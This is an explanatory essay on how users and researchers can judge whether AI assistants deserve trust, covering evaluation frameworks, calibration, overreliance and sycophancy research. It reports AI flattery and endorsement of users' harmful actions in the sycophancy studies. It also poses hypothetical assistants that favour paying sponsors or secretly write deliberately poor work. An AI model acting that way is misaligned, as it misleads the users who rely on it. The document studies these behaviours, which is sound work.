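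They illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces falsehoods. Whether people believe those falsehoods depends on who they are, what they are using the system for and how clearly the product labels its output. Damage to public knowledge depends partly on whether there are fact-checkers. Two systems can therefore rank differently at different layers. Suppose one assistant is wrong 2% of the time and its users catch none of the errors, while another is wrong 5% of the time and its users catch 70% of them. The first is more accurate, but it misleads its users in 2% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the second.

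Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few looked at human interaction or systemic impact. That survey is three years old, but the imbalance seems to have lasted. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues reviewed papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that sociotechnical aspects were still less explored than technical attributes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which covers the same three layers, repeats the warning that capability tests are not sufficient evidence of real-world harm.

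### Manzini and colleagues' three levels

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, by Manzini and colleagues, shares four of its six authors with Weidinger and colleagues' scheme, and both works divide their subject into three, so the divisions are easy to confuse. Weidinger and colleagues classify evaluations by what they examine. Manzini and colleagues classify the evidence users need by where someone has to act to provide it: in the assistant's design, in the developer's organisation, or outside the developer.

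Under a sociotechnical framework, developers need to do research that makes an assistant less likely to pursue aims nobody intended, and to test it rigorously throughout development. They also need to use experiments, interviews and usage records to find out which features give users false impressions. Some human-like features can stay. For example, a friendly calculus tutor may encourage a teenager to work harder without misleading her about what it can do.

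Manzini and colleagues list several kinds of evidence about a company's organisational practices: published principles, internal review bodies, a properly funded plan for finding and reducing risks, test teams independent of those who build the assistant, secure infrastructure, and procedures for monitoring the product after release. They also want developers to make claims precise enough that someone could prove them false. For example, someone who can inspect the servers could check the claim "We delete payment details within 30 days", whereas "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to check.

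Third-party governance consists of the rules a developer works under and the outsiders who enforce those rules or monitor the developer, such as regulators, standards bodies, auditors and civil society groups. Their job is to make sure the developer's internal checks are genuine, hold it accountable, and give users a way to complain and seek redress.

An experiment on whether users notice wrong flights belongs to Weidinger and colleagues' human interaction layer, whoever runs it. In Manzini and colleagues' scheme, it is evidence about design if the developer runs it to improve the product, and part of third-party governance if a regulator runs it to check the developer's claims. The levels in this scheme overlap, since monitoring after release appears under both design and organisational practices.

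### Whether users need all three

Manzini and colleagues give three reasons why evidence about design falls short. First, models are complex, and some behaviour appears only when developers enlarge a model, retrain it or give it unusual inputs. Researchers disagree about how common such surprises are. Second, deployment is too varied for developers to foresee every use, particularly once assistants deal with other people's assistants. Two assistants might compete for the same concert tickets, or have to agree on a restaurant for users with opposite tastes. Third, assistants give developers access to sensitive information, which users expect developers to protect.

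The first two reasons show that testing before release leaves gaps, but evidence about the company does not automatically fill them. Reading a company's published principles is no better than testing for predicting odd behaviour. A team that watches for failures and can quickly withdraw a faulty version is more useful, so these reasons support some items on the organisational list much more than others. The ticket example supports outside rules, because a single company can't settle how assistants should compete for tickets.

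The reason about data is stronger, because even a perfect test of the assistant's answers would not show who can read the user's passport number on the developer's servers. Better design, such as keeping the number on her phone, could reduce the problem, but she would then need some assurance that it stays there.

Users mostly learn about an assistant's design from the company that developed it. Unless an outsider has repeated a test, users have to rely on the company's reported score, so their evidence about the design is only as good as their evidence that the company is trustworthy.

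They give four reasons why the developer's own evidence falls short in turn:

- **Systemic risks.** No developer acting alone can deal with the effects of widespread adoption, such as those on employment. This is a good reason to regulate AI, but it hardly bears on whether one user can trust one assistant to book a flight.
- **Legitimate secrecy.** Developers may have safety reasons for withholding some details. Here a confidential inspection would help, because an inspector could examine what the public can't see and report the result.
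- **Conflicting incentives.** A company's commercial aims can compete with its users' interests. This weakens its evidence directly, since a company that secretly sells places in its ranking can publish the same principles as one that doesn't.
- **Immature standards.** AI companies often develop internal practices by trial and error, without clear evidence that these work. The problem should shrink as the field gains experience, whereas the conflict of incentives will remain.

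Manzini and colleagues also note that a company can gain in reputation as soon as it signs up to a commitment, and often suffers little for later breaking it.

Outside checks can also fail. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one betrayal of customers' trust. The company's cars ran software that lowered emissions during official tests, so for years the tests reassured buyers about cars that polluted far more on the road. With assistants, divided responsibility adds to the difficulty. The firm that trains a model can't foresee every product that others will build on it, and the firm that sells the assistant may have no access to the model's workings, so each can blame the other when a booking goes wrong.

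Manzini and colleagues conclude that effective measures must be in place at all three levels. The first two levels leave gaps, for the reasons they give, but it doesn't follow that every user has to examine all three. Users can reasonably rely on competent inspectors, as patients do with an unfamiliar anaesthetist. The inspectors need evidence about design and organisation, so that evidence has to exist even if users never read it. Users need less evidence for low-stakes tasks they can judge themselves, such as choosing a restaurant.

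### Checklists of trustworthy properties

Several official bodies have described trustworthy AI by listing properties a system should have. Manzini and colleagues summarise two of these lists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for systems that are reliable, safe, resilient, transparent, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. The European Commission's expert group calls for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust.

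An assistant that favours sponsors could do well on the NIST list. Even if it gives the same answer to the same request, withstands attacks, protects personal data, treats all customers alike and discloses its commissions in the terms of service, the user in Chicago may still pay $60 more than she needed to. A notice on the booking screen, which real transparency arguably requires, would help her, but the list does not name serving the user's interests as a property. "Ethical" might cover this, though an assessor would then have to decide what ethics requires of a travel assistant and find out how the company makes its money.

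A system can have every listed property and still harm a user who relies on it for something nobody tested, perhaps because its friendly tone made her overconfident. An assessment also goes out of date if the developer changes its business model. The official frameworks provide some protection against these problems because they also set out what developers, deployers and users should do at different stages of a system's life.

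Researchers have favoured some properties over others. Of the 43 papers in the 2025 review by Mehrotra and colleagues, 21 mention transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, 12 mention accountability and 12 explainability, but only three mention safety and three reliability. The reviewers found no explicit method for verifying or validating trustworthiness in 34 of the papers. That figure overstates how often researchers neglected verification, because some of these papers are conceptual and had nothing to test. Still, a list of properties does little to help users if nobody has a sound way to confirm that an assistant has them.

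People may also have good reasons to distrust a system that meets every formal principle. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) describes people who distrust AI because of experiences of surveillance, discrimination and exclusion. Such experiences are evidence about institutions, which a list of system properties leaves out. How relevant that evidence is to a particular system depends on the case. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening software has learned something about how landlords use software, but much less about a travel assistant from an unrelated company.

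### Objections to the approach

A sociotechnical framework can be tested if researchers limit the parts of the system they make claims about. Without limits, it could take in everything from training data to employment law, and its defenders could always blame a failure on some part of the system. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They advise researchers to include at least one technical and one social element, and to state which parts of the system an evaluation covers. A researcher could predict, for example, that two assistants built on the same model will choose different flights if only one of the developers takes commissions. If both chose equally well for their users, knowing about the commissions would have added nothing to the evaluation.

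The objection applies more strongly to the three levels as a whole, because people can use them to decide where to look for evidence but can't draw predictions from them by themselves. Manzini and colleagues leave open how much evaluation is enough to justify trust, so users can't yet use the framework to judge whether a given assistant passes or fails.

They also wrote before assistants that could act for people were widely used. They said that highly capable assistants did not yet exist, called their approach "anticipatory and speculative", and asked for empirical work to complement it. Some of their premises don't depend on how capable assistants are. For example, in 2024 users could not see what a developer did with their data, and they still can't. The predictions about assistants getting in each other's way do depend on capability, and need evidence from real use.

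Later papers have adopted similar ideas more than they have tested them. In their 2025 review, Mehrotra and colleagues include ethical charters and internal review bodies, both recommended by Manzini and colleagues, among the ways of measuring trustworthiness. But Manzini and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could not show that companies with such bodies build better assistants. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), about AI agents that write code, likewise combines technical quality with accountability, ethical alignment and how agents fit into human teams. It adds that nobody can establish trustworthiness once and for all, so people must keep adjusting their trust as they work with the agents.

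A further objection is that all six authors worked at Google, which develops the Gemini assistant. Their statement about their own position discusses their cultural and educational backgrounds but not their employer. But the paper names profit as a motive that can compete with users' interests, and it argues that companies' internal practices may not be enough. Readers can also check its reasoning without trusting its authors.

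Choosing which practices to recommend is more a matter of judgement, and there the employer is more of a concern. Large companies can afford review bodies and separate test teams more easily than small ones. The organisational list also omits disclosure of who pays developers when an assistant makes a booking, although the paper's example of misplaced trust is an assistant that favours paying companies. Manzini and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and for the user in Chicago this disclosure would be the first item to add.

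## Judging whether an assistant is competent

The claim that an assistant is good at booking travel is too vague to check. Competence is the ability to do a stated task at a stated rate of success, and the rate a user needs depends on how much she could lose if the assistant is wrong. By the earlier calculation, the user in Chicago can accept flights without checking them only if the assistant is right more than 95% of the time.

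A user doesn't know how often an assistant is actually right. She can try to estimate this from published tests, how sure the assistant sounds, or her own experience with it.

### What a published score covers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. In May 2026, the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% must therefore give it tasks less than a fifth as long.

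The horizon would be much shorter at the 95% success rate that the user needs for flights. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, then odds that are even at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 3 hours would reach 19 to 1, or 95%, at a little under half an hour. This extrapolation is rough, partly because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, but it suggests that a 16-hour horizon is much less useful than it seems for anyone who needs high reliability.

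A person may need less than half an hour to book a flight, but the user can't infer from this that the assistant will book hers correctly. METR's tasks come mainly from software work and have definite criteria for success, while success on her request depends on what she means by a short connection. Testers also usually examine a model, whereas she uses a product to which a travel company has added its own instructions and search tools. Even an excellent model can miss the best flight if the company's search covers only half the airlines.

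A small change in the task can greatly change an assistant's score. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave three models the same multiple-choice exam questions in five languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 81% right in English and 78% in German. The smallest model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 59% to 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Meta lists German as a supported language. The German questions were machine translations, but GPT-4o lost only three points on them, so bad translation probably explains little of Llama's fall. A German speaker who saw only Llama's English score would have expected it to do much better in German than it did.

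A score is also an average, so even if a test matched the user's task exactly, she would learn how often the assistant fails but not which of its answers are wrong. To identify those, she needs a signal that comes with each answer, and the most obvious one is the assistant's confidence.

### Calibration

An assistant is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. With a calibrated assistant, a user could easily decide what to trust, for example by accepting flights it suggests with more than 95% confidence and checking the rest.

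The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into *M* groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and in each bin compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the bins *m* = 1, …, *M*,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. Each bin's gap counts in proportion to its size, and a perfectly calibrated assistant scores 0.

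Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about visa rules.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. The assistant's average confidence is 75% and its overall accuracy is 70%. Comparing only these averages would show just five points of overconfidence, because the two larger errors are in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. The ECE counts both errors but doesn't show their direction. Ten answers are also too few to be sure, because an assistant that was right 90% of the time would still get three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time.

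A well-calibrated assistant can still leave a user with no idea which answers to check. For example, an assistant that attached 70% confidence to every answer and was right on 70% of them would have an ECE of 0. The user also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination is worse than chance in the visa example, where a user who checked only the five less confident answers would catch one error and miss two.

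Users also have to judge from an answer's text how likely it is to be correct. If the wording misleads them, their confidence can be poorly calibrated even when the model's is well calibrated.

### How well models judge their own answers

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of models' calibration. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to its main analyses in advance. They asked 11 models to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. The questions ranged from science trivia to logic problems from the American law school entrance test. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

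That nine-point average hides the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. The models were overconfident on difficult sets such as the logic problems, where they got 59% right, and mostly underconfident on the easier science and reading questions. Because those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same.

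LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, and asks it to guess the age at death. The model then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues could calculate the correct confidence from US life tables. For a guess of age *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

*p* = Σ *S*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, summed over the ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

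where *S*ᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age *i* and *q*ᵢ the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. With the one-year margin, the models reported 34% confidence on average when the true probability was 10%. With the 20-year margin they reported 81%, and the true probability was 92%. They did lower their confidence when the task got harder, but not nearly enough.

Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, where users most needed a warning. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. If confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

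The five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models did far better than the other six. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stated confidence of 53% and an accuracy of 54%. For Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, the figures were 80% and 53%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these results are out of date. Predicting lifespans is also an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers excluded 54 replies that expressed uncertainty in words such as "maybe", though these could have warned a user.

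Part of the miscalibration seems to come from how developers turn a base model into an assistant. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six openly available models on exam questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it increased the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Formatting the questions as a chat increased the ECE by almost another 0.03.

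They also found that a model has more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on how they asked. The effect ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model when it gave percentages to 46 points for the larger Qwen model when it chose among verbal ratings.

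A user can imitate this by opening a new conversation, pasting in the assistant's answer as her own suggestion, and asking how likely it is to be correct. The reply should be less overconfident on average, though a model can also err by agreeing with whatever its user proposes. The model still has the same gaps in its knowledge, so this does not replace looking up the visa rule.

### How well people judge models' answers

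Even when a model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, its answers may not convey that confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information fails to reach readers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o on trivia. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence, a probability that ordinary users never see. They then showed the questions and the model's explanations to 301 people, who each estimated how likely 40 of the answers were to be right.

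In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Their estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.6 for every model, compared with about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on trivia for the models' internal confidence. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. UC Irvine (2025), reporting the work's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, said that people generally overestimate how accurate these outputs are.

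Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to more accurate assistants might well guess too high on such a set, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people overestimate assistants in everyday use. The choice of questions is a less convincing explanation for why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the set contained many of both.

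In the second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers had a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People gave higher estimates for longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones: the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. A user who finds a detailed answer more convincing than a brief one is therefore probably responding to its length.

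### When the assistant says it isn't sure

The readers in that second experiment trusted "I am somewhat sure" more than "I am not sure", and "I am sure" most of all. But Steyvers and colleagues had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so people followed the wording even when it meant nothing. A user misled this way would waste time checking a good answer marked "I am not sure", and acting on a bad one marked "I am sure" could cost her a ticket.

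Stated uncertainty helps if it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses with low-confidence wording when the model's confidence was below one threshold, high-confidence wording when it was above another, and medium-confidence wording when it was between the two. Among these responses, people's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, though people generally remained less well calibrated than the models. Nobody used an assistant that worked this way, so the result shows only what such a design could achieve.

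Assistants that choose their own wording match it to their accuracy much less closely. Rathi and colleagues prompted models to express certainty or doubt in every answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Averaged across languages, the two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers, which were no more accurate than their hesitant ones.

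Rathi and colleagues also tested how people react to such wording. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese who also spoke English, and gave them 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. Participants saw only the start of the assistant's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table combines their choices with GPT-4o's error rates.

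| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is an estimate of how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model words it strongly. It multiplies error rates on exam questions by reliance rates on geography questions. Rathi and colleagues did not observe this outcome, because their participants never saw a complete answer. If people are better at spotting strongly worded errors than the estimate assumes, the true risk is lower.

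The Japanese results are the most useful for designers, because a developer that tested its wording only on English speakers would have missed them. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, with weak expressions in 59% of its answers, but the same people also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so the hedging protected them less than it should have. This is presumably because polite Japanese is full of hedges that express little doubt.

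Most assistants do not hedge unless asked, so an answer that expresses no doubt is weak evidence that the assistant has none. Yet earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Many assistants explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help people rely on the right answers. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noted what made them believe or doubt it. They then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 other people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Every participant saw all the combinations of right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links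 to sources.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants who saw either feature felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Skipping that question can save time when the answer is right, but users may miss a chance to discover the mistake when it is wrong.

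The benefit of sources probably depends on their quality and on whether people use them. Kim and colleagues mention research in which AI search engines often cited pages that did not support their claims, and another study in which participants rarely clicked on links. The Reuters Institute survey also found that few people who get news from AI regularly click on them. Links that nobody opens could even make an answer look better supported than it is.

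People relied less on Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. A traveller would probably also hesitate if an assistant recommended a nonstop flight and then mentioned a change in Newark. This evidence is weaker, because the contradictions arose naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers highlight contradictions for users, but want them to test this before releasing it. Highlighting would catch only some errors, because an assistant that misreads a date and then reasons correctly from the wrong date doesn't contradict itself.

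A later preregistered experiment suggests that explanations may increase reliance without improving accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

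People followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their decisions were no more accurate. In analyses they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that the additional reliance seemed to come largely from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably, even though timing started only after the full text had appeared. Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to make decisions less accurate, but found no clear evidence of that. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction outperformed GPT-4o, compared with 23% to 24% of those who got persuasive explanations, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

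A user could ask a second assistant to read the explanation for her. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar, with only language models as judges. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assessed a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, with and without a written explanation. In one task, they estimated the size of the forecast's error. They were right 42% of the time with the underlying figures alone and 39% with the explanation as well, a difference too small to be meaningful.

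Across five such tasks, Lukassen and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from explanations, but the AI judges reported more confidence when given additional text, even if it had no useful content. Explanations also seemed to make the judges worse at detecting forecasts based on abnormal data. This suggests that a second assistant can also be misled by a fluent explanation, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

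Despite these results, an explanation helps a user when it contains something she can check, such as how the assistant interpreted "short connections", but it harms her when she feels reassured just because the assistant gave one.

### Slowing the user down

Designers can also change what the user has to do before she accepts an answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a comparison of such measures by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance, while some other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. A slower decision raises *c*, the cost of checking in the earlier calculation. A forced two-minute delay may be worth it when booking a $780 flight, but when choosing a restaurant it could outweigh the mistakes it prevents.

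A stronger measure is to hide the assistant's answer until the user has committed to her own. She can then notice a disagreement she might have missed had she read the assistant's answer first. But this works only if she knows something about the question. On the exam questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Their independent judgement was worse than the model's, so relying on it more would have made their results worse.

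Most people know more about their own trips than about exam physics. A user who writes down "one stop, around $800, home by Sunday" before asking the assistant has a standard that the assistant's answer can't influence. She will notice if it proposes $1,100 or a Monday return, without having to find the flight herself.

### Learning from experience

We might expect people who use an assistant for months to learn when it fails. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students in California as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. The students first attended an 80-minute class with a demonstration and a short exercise. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

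After the class, 49% of students reported more trust in Copilot and 17% reported less. After the project, 39% reported a further rise and 37% a fall. Of the 26 students whose trust fell during the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code. The feature had an obvious purpose, to let a programmer click on a function and jump to its definition, so students could tell the code was wrong if the jump failed, however confident Copilot sounded.

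Shah and colleagues measured how much the students trusted Copilot but not whether that trust matched its accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether greater experience improved the students' judgement. A short introduction was apparently enough to make Copilot feel predictable, which suggests caution. Agreement with the statement "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose by one point on a five-point scale during the class, before the students had done any substantial work with Copilot.

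Other faults in code stay hidden. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure. An insecure program can run normally until someone attacks it, so its author sees no sign that anything is wrong. Similarly, travellers find out about a wrong date at the airport, but may never learn that a better flight cost $60 less.

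Even when errors are visible, a user learns slowly how reliable an assistant is. An assistant that books trips correctly 95% of the time would still have almost a 5% chance of getting 59 bookings in a row right, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. By the usual statistical standard, the user therefore needs 59 flawless bookings before she can conclude that the assistant is right more than 95% of the time. At six trips a year, that takes nearly ten years. If she notices only half of the bad bookings, 59 that look fine are evidence only that it is right more than 90% of the time. She can learn faster about tasks the assistant does every day, such as summarising emails, provided she sometimes reads the originals.

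No developer will leave an assistant unchanged for ten years. An update may replace the model, its instructions or its tools, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier bookings. Most updates probably improve average accuracy, but they may not improve it on the user's own tasks. An update can also change how reliable the assistant is when it says "I'm certain". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that further training made models more accurate but worse calibrated. They compared raw models with finished ones, not one release with the next, but an update could have the same effect. A user who had learned to rely on "I'm certain" could then no longer do so safely.

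She can save ten requests whose answers she knows and that the assistant has handled correctly, then repeat them after an update. If the new version fails on one in five such requests, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails on one in twenty, which is too often to leave flight bookings unchecked, her chance of seeing one is only 40%.

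## Judging whether an assistant is aligned with its user

A competent assistant can still work against the person using it, for example by putting a sponsor's flight first. Alignment is harder to test than competence, because a tester must first decide what serving the user means.

### Four things alignment can mean

Suppose a man plans to spend his $60,000 savings on a food truck. His budget leaves out insurance and the winter months, when he will have few customers. He shows the plan to his assistant and writes, "Tell me this is a great idea." How an aligned assistant should respond depends on which meaning of alignment we use.

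| Meaning of alignment | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | Call the plan a great idea, because he asked it to |
| Satisfying present preferences | Give the reply he would enjoy most now, which is probably praise |
| Serving longer-term interests | Point out the missing costs before he spends the money |
| Respecting values | Help him weigh the risk against what he cares about, such as working for himself, and leave the decision to him |

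A user's instructions and preferences conflict if he asks for brutal criticism and then hates reading it. His interests and values can also conflict. If he wants to start a food truck, an assistant that refuses to help at all might save his money, but it would override his wish to be his own boss.

Praise does little harm when no decision depends on it. If he had already bought the truck and wanted encouragement on opening day, an assistant could reasonably give it. But before he spends the money, he needs to hear about the insurance, even though he asked for something else.

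A user can tell immediately whether an assistant did what she asked and whether she likes the reply, but she may not learn for months whether it served her longer-term interests. By then, many other things will have affected the outcome. Feeling understood is therefore mostly evidence that the assistant has satisfied her present preferences, which it can do by agreeing with her.

### When the user's aim would harm others

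The same man now asks his assistant to write twenty fake one-star reviews of a rival's truck. His instruction is clear, he would be pleased with the result, and the reviews might help his business in the long run. If he sees nothing wrong with fake reviews, they don't conflict with his values either, so an assistant aligned only with him would write them.

The man who wants fake reviews still has a reason to want assistants that refuse to write them. His rival can use an assistant too, and he is better off if no assistant writes fake reviews than if they all do. He can therefore trust an assistant with a limit that protects other people, as long as he can find out about the limit and the assistant refuses openly. If it pretended to help but deliberately wrote unconvincing reviews, he could no longer rely on its work for anything else.

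In practice, the developer mostly decides what counts as harm, within the law. Fraud is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether an assistant should help a woman persuade her sister to stop seeing their father. People with different religious or family traditions would give different answers, and a cautious developer might have the assistant refuse mainly to protect the developer's own reputation. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to respect other people's clear rights and otherwise follow the user's values, even where most people would disagree with them.

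Researchers who measure sycophancy face the same question, since they need some standard for when an assistant should have disagreed with its user.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often assistants side with their users and how this affects trust. The article appeared in *Science* in March. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contained two of the article's three experiments on people.

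Earlier researchers had mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements. Cheng and colleagues looked at a social form, in which a model endorses the user's actions or flatters her self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with her, as when she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you".

They tested 11 models on three sets of texts and calculated an endorsement rate:

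endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that do not).

| Texts | Models' average endorsement rate | People's endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | about 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where the verdict went against the writer | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions | 47% | not measured |

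Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did (50% in the preprint). These figures seem to be percentage points. On the quarrels, the human rate was zero, so the gap of 51 can't be a ratio, and 49 is about the average of that gap and the 48 reported for the advice questions. On the advice questions, where the human rate was 39%, the models endorsed 87% of the actions if "48%" means points, but only 58% if it means a ratio.

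The zero in the table results from how the researchers chose the quarrels. They included only those where the forum had blamed the writer, so any disagreement with the forum counted as sycophancy. A model that blamed everyone would have got a perfect score. The verdicts also reflect the norms of one mostly American online community, although the results were similar when other people judged the quarrels.

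For the advice questions and harmful actions, the rate leaves out replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, or 29%. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the replies with no clear position. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the exact rates may not hold for today's assistants.

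### Agreement and trust

Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond to an assistant that takes their side. In one experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. Forum readers had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version that blamed the writer.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed with GPT-4o a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable for the other half.

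Participants rated two kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that an assistant is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust is the belief that it is truthful, considerate and genuine, and has integrity and goodwill. The table shows the average ratings for the agreeing version minus those for the disagreeing one.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
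|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again | +13% | +13% |

In the live chat, both groups used the same model, and the researchers had decided which group it would agree with before anyone described a conflict. Its agreement was therefore no evidence that a person had behaved well, yet those who received it thought the assistant more capable and more honest. Participants also described the agreeing version as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one, so an impression of objectivity is a poor guide to whether an assistant has considered both sides.

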